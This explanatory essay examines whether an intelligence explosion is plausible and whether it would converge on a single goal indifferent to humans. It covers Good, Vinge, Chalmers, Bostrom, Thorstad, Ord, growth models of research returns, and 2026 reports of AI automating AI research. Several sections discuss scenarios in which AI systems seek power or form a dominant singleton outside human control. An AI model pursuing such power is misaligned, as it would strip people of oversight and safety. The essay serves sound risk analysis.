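# Would an intelligence explosion converge on a single goal, and would that goal leave room for humans?

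## What is claimed when people speak of a singularity with a single goal?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which machines can improve machines and progress runs too fast for people to follow or control. In the classic picture, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement. If it speeds up enough to fit years of advances into months or less, it becomes an intelligence explosion. The explosion would end in a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. In many versions, this system would pursue a single goal with overwhelming ability and would have no reason to attend to humans. Strictly, a singularity is growth that becomes infinite in finite time, but most writers on AI use the word more loosely for the transformation that an intelligence explosion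 would bring.

### Where the picture came from

The worry is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) lists this remark among the early arguments on the subject. Later writers kept returning to the version by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

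Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be left far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built before 2000.

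The argument is very short and gives no rate of improvement. A machine that can design a better machine might take a week to produce one twice as good, or a decade to produce one that is one per cent better, which is why later writers turned to growth models. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had come closer to estimating the cost. He guessed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. One with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. From that stage he expected science to move far faster than ever before. He put the date at 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought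 this unlikely.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this runaway. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported, about accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge cited the remark but thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind rather than the creation of superhuman minds. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he counted computer networks, brain–computer interfaces and improved human biology as possible routes to it alongside AI. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued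 its disturbing part, which is that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought a much more optimistic version of the idea to a mass audience. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) started from long-run exponential trends in information technology and put less weight on any one machine. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the early 2000s. He wrote that growth would stay finite but would look vertical to anyone whose mind had not been enhanced, and he expected most people to enhance theirs. Two decades later, *The Singularity is Nearer* still gave a date of around 2045, described the event as a merger of human brains with computing in the cloud, and called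 the word "singularity" a metaphor.

In 2026 the word "singularity" returned to the news as a description of the present. Shivam recounts in *AI singularity explained* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk posted much the same that week. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the claim in an October lecture at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) relies on Vinge's definition and predicts that science as a whole will speed up. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy answered Altman that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". This exchange is almost entirely about speed. Whether the thing that speeds up has one goal, and what that goal would mean for people, is a separate question on which the older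 writers also disagreed.

### Three claims that come apart

The classic picture joins three claims, and it helps to give each a name.

- **Runaway improvement:** once machines do the work of improving machines, progress accelerates until they far surpass people.
- **A single optimum:** intelligence, pushed far enough, arrives at one thing, whether that is one best mind, one goal or one system in charge.
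- **Indifference:** the resulting system would have no reason to attend to humans, because it would neither need them nor care about them.

Good thought runaway improvement would "unquestionably" follow once the right machine existed, but he did not claim that the machines would be indifferent to humans. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Kurzweil also leaves out the claim of indifference, but for a different reason. If people merge with their technology until no line remains between human and machine, there is no separate system that could be indifferent to humans.

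Vinge also expected runaway growth in intelligence and shared much of the fear about it, listing human extinction among the possible outcomes. But he did not picture one agent with one fixed aim. He expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He thought that our ordinary notions of good and evil rest on "isolated, immutable minds", which would no longer be the norm.

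Someone can believe in a single optimum without expecting an intelligence explosion, because the belief doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. A person might think that AI will take two centuries to pass human ability, and also that there is one best way to reason or that any sufficiently wise mind would arrive at the same morality. The belief about morality is even a reason to doubt that such a mind would be indifferent to humans, since a morality shared by every wise mind would presumably include some objection to harming people.

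AI systems could be indifferent to humans even without an intelligence explosion or an optimal goal to converge on. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, treats rapid self-improvement and the danger of power-seeking AI as two distinct arguments. Rapid self-improvement would make power-seeking worse, but the review also describes ways for AI systems to gain power without improving themselves rapidly. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of merely capable systems could have great collective power if they cooperated. People might also hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Millions of such systems could have a thousand different goals, none of which includes human welfare.

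The three claims are logically separate, but if one is true, another may become more likely. For example, a very fast runaway would give rivals less time to catch up with the leading project, making a single dominant system more likely. The complete picture requires all three claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Refuting the complete picture would not show that the future is safe, since some of its parts would be dangerous alone.

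### What an optimum is

"Optimum" is a term from optimisation, the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. For example, a walker on a row of six squares, each with a height, wants to get as high as possible but can see only the neighbouring squares. The walker steps to the higher neighbour and stops when neither is higher than the current square.

Suppose the heights are 2, 4, 7, 9, 6, 3. This landscape has only one peak, so the walker ends on the 9 from every starting square. Anyone who knows the landscape can therefore predict where the walk ends without knowing where it began.

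Now suppose the heights are 2, 5, 3, 4, 9, 6. A walker who starts on any of the first three squares stops on the 5, because both squares beside it are lower. A walker who starts on any of the last three stops on the 9. Both follow the same rule perfectly, so only the starting point decides which peak they reach. The 5 is a local optimum (higher than everything near it) and the 9 is the global optimum (higher than everything else). A walker who could see three squares ahead would find the 9 from anywhere. Better search can therefore get a walker off a lower peak, but only if it reaches far enough.

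A landscape can also have more than one highest point. If the first 5 in that row were a 9, two places would tie for the best score, and the scores would give no reason to prefer either. The heights also depend on the measure someone picked. A row of cars ranked by speed has its peak in a different place from the same row ranked by fuel economy. Saying that intelligence has a single optimum therefore means claiming that one measure is the right one and that it has one highest point. For the claim to predict anything, it must also be true that self-improving systems would reach that point from wherever they start.

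### One best mind, one shared goal, or one system in charge

People who speak of a single optimum can mean three different things, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between them.

*One best possible mind.* On this reading, each square in the landscape is a possible mind, and its height is that mind's intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has given this reading its most exact form with AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run and that by construction gets the top score on one formal measure of intelligence. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the premise. In remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they argue that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing, because AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

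One claim is that all very intelligent agents come to share the same final goal, whatever goals they start with. The main precursor of this view is Immanuel Kant, who held that the moral law binds every rational being simply because it is rational. Among recent philosophers, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon come close to this view. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon argue that intelligence in the full sense includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals, and that a system with this ability would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might well not keep its original goal. The rival view, called the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

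One claim is that a single system with a single goal will dominate. This doesn't depend on a landscape of minds or goals, because a system can come to dominate by being first, by being strongest or by absorbing its rivals. I. J. Good thought in 1962 that there should sooner or later be only one of his "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he expected the two machines to confer and merge. He added that with tight enough communication it would be "a matter of definition" whether the world had one machine or several. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later supplied the standard word, singleton, for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. He has argued that the first superintelligence might gain enough of a lead to form one.

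Bostrom's position shows how much the readings differ. He takes seriously the possibility of a dominant system, but as the best-known defender of the orthogonality thesis, he does not expect intelligence to determine that system's goal. On his view, a single system pursuing a single goal might dominate the world, but the goal would depend on how that system came to be. Similarly, Hutter's AIXI seeks as much reward as possible, and whoever defines the reward decides what it pursues.

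### Skill and destination

Being good at reaching goals is different from having a particular goal, as a route planner illustrates. The planner uses a map, travel times and a method for finding the quickest path. If one driver in York asks for a route north to Edinburgh and another asks for a route south to London, it uses the same map and method for both. Adding live traffic data and a faster search makes the planner better at finding routes to both cities, but gives neither driver a reason to change destination.

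Researchers disagree about whether an advanced AI system would resemble a route planner in this respect. A route planner cannot ask whether London is worth visiting, and Müller and Cannon's argument depends on the premise that a truly intelligent system could. The example does show that skill and goal are different properties, so anyone who claims a link between them has to argue for it.

A final goal is something an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of something) wants for its own sake, such as a driver's goal of being in Edinburgh. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve something else. Two drivers with different destinations both want a full tank, though neither wants petrol for its own sake. Even agents with opposed final goals can share an instrumental goal in this way.

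A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. An agent's choices can then be described as seeking the highest expected number, which is the average of the numbers for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the northbound driver gives 10 to reaching Edinburgh, 4 to getting only as far as Newcastle, and 0 to being stuck in York. The fast road has a 70 per cent chance of getting her to Edinburgh and a 30 per cent chance of leaving her stuck in York, so its expected value is 7. The slow road is certain to get her to Newcastle, so its value is 4, and she takes the fast road. If snow cuts the chance of reaching Edinburgh to 30 per cent, the fast road's value falls to 3 and she settles for Newcastle. She chooses differently because the odds have changed, but her final goal is the same.

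In this debate, saying that a system "wants" something usually means that it reliably steers towards some outcomes and away from others, which does not require feelings. The economist Ajay Agrawal, one of the sceptics whom Shivam cites, objects that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. Good answered a similar objection in 1962 with the example of homing missiles, which behave as if they were motivated whether or not they feel anything.

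A single utility function also does not mean a single simple aim. A person who values friends, music and a quiet house, and who trades them off consistently, has one utility function. So does the superintelligence in the stock example, which values only paperclips and turns the world into them. Both have "one goal" in the formal sense, but they would leave very different amounts of room for anybody else.

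## Why might self-improvement run away, and why might it not?

I. J. Good never listed the assumptions behind his argument for an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated them by writing the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects it has to say which step fails. Most of the later dispute is about one of those steps.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

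Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
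4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is far more cautious than Vinge's dates. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban or lack of interest.

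Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine that obeys physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation would match the original brain more closely without being more intelligent. By contrast, programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

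The third premise is Good's runaway. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, and each machine can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first one. This relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that designers' skill at designing intelligent machines grows in the same proportion as their intelligence. If the gains shrink instead, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, however many generations follow.

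Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he answers it briefly. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 per cent. Even among people, he argues, a fairly small difference in design ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance. He also thinks self-improvement is unlikely to get stuck on a local peak, like the walker on the row of squares, because the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions and because designers can spot a promising region some way off and move straight to it. He thinks an explosion is most likely to be stopped by a lack of motivation, with people or machines choosing not to build the next system.

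### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the problem into effort and difficulty. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of both Chalmers and Bostrom, gives the formula as:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort put into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. At first people supply all the effort. Once the machine does much of the design work, each improvement to it also adds to the effort.

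Suppose effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, stays constant, a machine twice as intelligent gains intelligence twice as fast, which is ordinary exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead halves each time intelligence doubles, a machine twice as intelligent gains intelligence four times as fast. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

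Bostrom supports falling recalcitrance by pointing to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He imagines a system whose capability doubles every 18 months while its designers put in roughly constant effort. Each doubling then adds twice as many units of capability as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit halves. Thorstad replies that transistor counts don't measure intelligence, and that chip makers kept Moore's law going only by doing more and more research.

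Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first simulated brain, give a system the whole Library of Congress to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these things may happen but sees no reason to think they would go on long enough to produce superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it "has only taken us so far". Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough. Thorstad says this merely restates the hope.

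Thorstad seems right that the record of chip progress does not show constant effort, so it can't support Bostrom's assumption about how fast recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, falls. But an explosion does not need recalcitrance to fall nearly that fast.

### A model of the loop

Recent models often avoid measuring intelligence. They track software quality, A, which is how much research a fixed stock of computers can do in a month. They also track R, the total research effort that people and machines have put in so far. The simplest version has two rules:

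- A = R^r
- once machines do all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to A.

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times software quality (A) doubles when cumulative research effort (R) doubles. Doubling R multiplies A by about 2.8 if r = 1.5, and by about 1.6 if r = 0.7. Under the second rule, software that is twice as good does research twice as fast on the same computers, so better software speeds up its own improvement.

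For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But research also runs twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(−(r−1)/r), times as long as the last.

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time taken, compared with the last doubling | First five doublings, in months, if the first takes 12 |
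|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0, 4.8 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings take a little over 58 months in total. This makes the model a singularity in the strict sense. In the middle row, growth is exponential and never becomes infinite in finite time. In the bottom row, software keeps improving without limit, but ever more slowly.

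Calculus gives the same result. Substituting the first rule into the second gives dR/dt = cR^r, where c is a constant. The solution is R^(1−r) = R₀^(1−r) − (r−1)ct, where R₀ is the initial effort. If r is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at a finite time, and R goes to infinity at that moment because its exponent is negative. If r is below 1, the right-hand side grows but stays finite, so R does too. If r is exactly 1, the formula doesn't apply, and R grows exponentially.

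Older arguments describe an extreme case of this model. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined machines taking over the work of making computers faster. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers run on the computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last only if doublings never get harder. Bostrom makes the same assumption when he describes falling recalcitrance. In the model above, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one approaches one half only as r becomes infinitely large, but any r above 1 is enough for a singularity.

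Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same threshold through the economics of growth. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses a standard equation with two kinds of drag. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. Economists often hold that these drags prevent even exponential growth if the number of researchers stays fixed. With AI it doesn't stay fixed: the amount of AI labour is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so better software means more labour. The loop can then outrun both drags if they are weak enough. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r. His r equals 2 − 1/r in the notation used here, and the two scales agree only at the threshold, 1.)

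### Why nothing would reach infinity

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses "singularity" in its strict sense, in which some quantity becomes infinite. Any upper bound on intelligence would rule that out, but intelligence could still rise very far before reaching the bound. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbolic curve can still describe part of a process well, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria well until they run out of food.

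Ord lists several possible ceilings on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. Training data may also lack what a system needs in some fields. These ceilings are at different levels of capability, so two explosions that started from different technology might stall at different levels.

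Time is another limit. In the equations above, each improvement feeds back instantly, but in practice someone or something has to design, train and test the next system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. If every cycle takes a month, ten months allow only ten finite improvements, and their total is finite however large each one is. Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If they do, even a fixed improvement per cycle would produce a singularity.

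Ord's examples of generation times range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for better training of new models, to seconds for changes to the software wrapped around an existing model. The very short loops improve only a small part of the whole system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while machines shortened the slower loops, settle into a very fast exponential once they could shorten them no further, and finally level off. That path has no singularity, but it could still be alarmingly fast.

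### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the assumption that very fast growth would continue across many orders of magnitude. He thinks a claim that strong should start with a low probability and needs a lot of evidence.

Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the remaining ones are deeper and shrewder. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines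 would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the remaining ideas themselves.

An explosion can still happen even if all of this is true. In the top row of the table, each doubling takes 59 per cent more research than the last, yet the process runs away. The outcome depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the speed of the researchers doing it.

Thorstad's own chip figures illustrate this. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings. If the eighteenfold rise in research effort was spread evenly over them, each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5. If chips had done all the research themselves, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, each doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the one before. Both assumptions are generous to the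 case for an explosion, and new chips also need new factories, which now cost billions of dollars each. Even so, returns in chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, were not too low for an explosion.

The calculation also bears on the objection that if self-improvement naturally led to an explosion, we would have seen one by now. Chip makers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and firms use their profits to buy better tools, managers and research, which bring in more profit. But neither process increases the supply of researchers in the way the model requires. Engineers still did the research on chips, and their number did not double with every generation of transistors. A firm that wants more researchers has to hire from a limited pool of people who took more than twenty years to raise and educate. AI software that does research, by contrast,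 could be copied onto every available computer in an afternoon.

Human history contains one feedback loop that sustained itself for a long time. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years population grew faster as it got larger, a pattern that fits hyperbolic growth. Thorstad cites the end of this acceleration as a warning. A well-known model from 1960 implied that world population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth stopped accelerating when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, and the United Nations has projected that population will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

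AI could have a weak link of its own. A thousand copies of one researcher share the same training and the same blind spots, so they may be worth much less than a thousand different people. The value of r may also change as software improves. An explosion that began with r at 1.5 would slow down if the remaining ideas became so hard to find that r fell below 1. This is the strongest form of the fishing argument, and it gives reason to doubt that an explosion would last, not that it could start.

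### Bottlenecks, physics and hardware

A process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can run as fast as you like and the last tenth can't run any faster, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity could all plausibly be the slow tenth.

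That is a good argument against a singularity, but it still allows for much faster progress than today's. Ord points out that if automated research ran ten times as fast as human research, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year. Researchers would also work on removing whatever was slowing them down, so a bottleneck would have to be both severe and hard to remove to keep progress close to its present pace.

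It is also unclear how close the physical limits are. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across and that packing in more makes chips hard to cool. He concludes that growth will slow. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that human brains are close to them, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound of intelligence. Both can be right, because the difficulties with transistors show that one way of improving hardware is running out, but not how much better software could become on existing chips.

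Thorstad's objection about hardware is harder for believers in an explosion to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence also grows only linearly when its inputs grow exponentially, even exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

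Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Researchers rate chess and Go programs by Elo score, which Ord points out is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one in a match. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten every decade, which is exponential. Neither description is uniquely correct. Ord also shows that taking the logarithm of a quantity does not change whether its curve reaches infinity, so the test for a singularity depends less on the choice of scale than the test for exponential growth does.

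The point about Elo does not obviously help with weather forecasts or protein folding. A better answer is that the growth model requires only that better software gets more research done, whether or not it is more intelligent. But this answer has a limitation, as Ord acknowledges. A model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, which is not the same as a mind far beyond any human one. Even with unlimited computing power, today's kinds of system might remain weak at tasks where nobody has a clean way to score the results. Predicting the superintelligence of the classic picture requires a further argument about what the extra labour would discover.

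### What one stretch of the curve can prove

Thorstad's last complaint is about the evidence for the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers defends by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad calls this comparison "local rather than global" because it samples one moment, and a very favourable one, when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but still could not have designed a computer.

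This objection succeeds. Nobody disputes that returns were sometimes high early on, and one example can't show that they would stay high through a long chain of machines. But Ord's mathematics implies that low returns over a limited range can't rule out an explosion either. Whether a process reaches a singularity depends on the whole curve, and stronger growth later can make up for weak growth in one stretch. Measurements over a limited range can therefore neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without an assumption about the rest of the curve. Ord still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against. The same caution applies to Thorstad's records of drug approvals, crop yields and chips, which all come from a world in which people did the research.

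### A weak and a strong version

Much of this argument depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. The strong version, which Thorstad attacks, is that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the transition would take anywhere from minutes to years. The weak version is only that automating AI research would produce a large amount of progress in a short time. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* divides the question in much this way and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that rapid changes large enough to matter for safety are credible.

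The weak version does not require r to be above 1. Suppose r is 0.7, and the next doubling of software quality would take human researchers 12 months but automated researchers, working in huge numbers and without sleep, only 1.2 months. The next four doublings would take the automated researchers about 1.6, 2.2, 2.9 and 3.9 months. Software would become 32 times as good within a year, compared with twice as good under human researchers. Progress would then slow, and the tenth doubling alone would take more than 17 months. The tenfold head start is invented for the example, but any large head start would produce a similar burst followed by a slowdown.

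Thorstad's objections are much weaker here. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Physical limits matter little to a process that stops well short of them, and a claim about a few years of compressed progress needs less extraordinary evidence than a claim about godlike machines. A bottleneck could still defeat the weak version by shrinking the head start, for example if automated researchers had to wait for the same slow experiments as human researchers.

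A short burst of self-improvement could also do a good deal of harm. Ord warns that AI capabilities might speed up more than safety research or public debate, and that each new model might be so far ahead of the last that nobody can learn from the mistakes intermediate models would have made. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could end up with a lead that would previously have taken years to build.

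## Is AI research now feeding on itself?

By autumn 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, so researchers could begin to compare the growth models with data. The best data come from the AI laboratories, which choose what to publish and want to impress investors. Outsiders have less reason to exaggerate, but they mostly infer what happens inside the laboratories from public records.

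### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The share of its AI research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures in a survey of the evidence. Its co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

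To get this figure, Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the company published the overall shares but not the list of tasks or their ratings, so outsiders cannot check the shares.

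The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI freed 26 per cent of staff time and changed nothing else, the same staff could do about 35 per cent more work. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, if checking the AI's work takes up much of the time saved.

The figures for code have the same weakness. AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But more code need not mean proportionally more progress. Anthropic staff surveyed about the model Claude Mythos Preview estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, which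 Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But GPT-6 still fails some of the company's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have a system that could design its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and calls it "not inevitable".

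### How much faster is progress?

AI progress sped up before AI systems did much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Human researchers could have produced this acceleration themselves by finding a better method.

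Faster progress alone therefore cannot show that AI research has begun to feed on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how much each gain in AI ability adds to later research with how quickly further research gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. In the paper's model, more money, staff or computing power makes progress faster without changing this number. Progress can also look ordinary for some time after the number passes 1.

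METR made the most direct outside measurement, examining Anthropic from August to October 2026 using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speedup.

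On those central figures, AI's contribution alone had made the pace about 1.8 times as fast. Most of this speedup came from AI helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The result also covers only one company and the kind of task on which AI is easiest to train and test.

### What past research implies about r

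Whether progress would accelerate after full automation depends on r, the returns to research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI. They measured software quality by training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. They measured research effort by counting the different authors who had published in the field.

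Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli compares two of these estimates with his own and with earlier ones by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden and by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Field or measure | Estimated by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
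| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency at a fixed level of performance | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for their third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, though that is the subfield that matters most for today's AI.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the estimates could be wrong. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that the data cover, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Counting authors is also a rough measure of effort, since the count depends on where one draws the border of a field.

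Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly research would accelerate if r stayed at these levels. They average Ho and Whitfill's results and find that doubling the research workforce multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6, while each doubling of software quality makes further progress about twice as hard. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce, so each doubling raises the pace by a factor of about 1.31 and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

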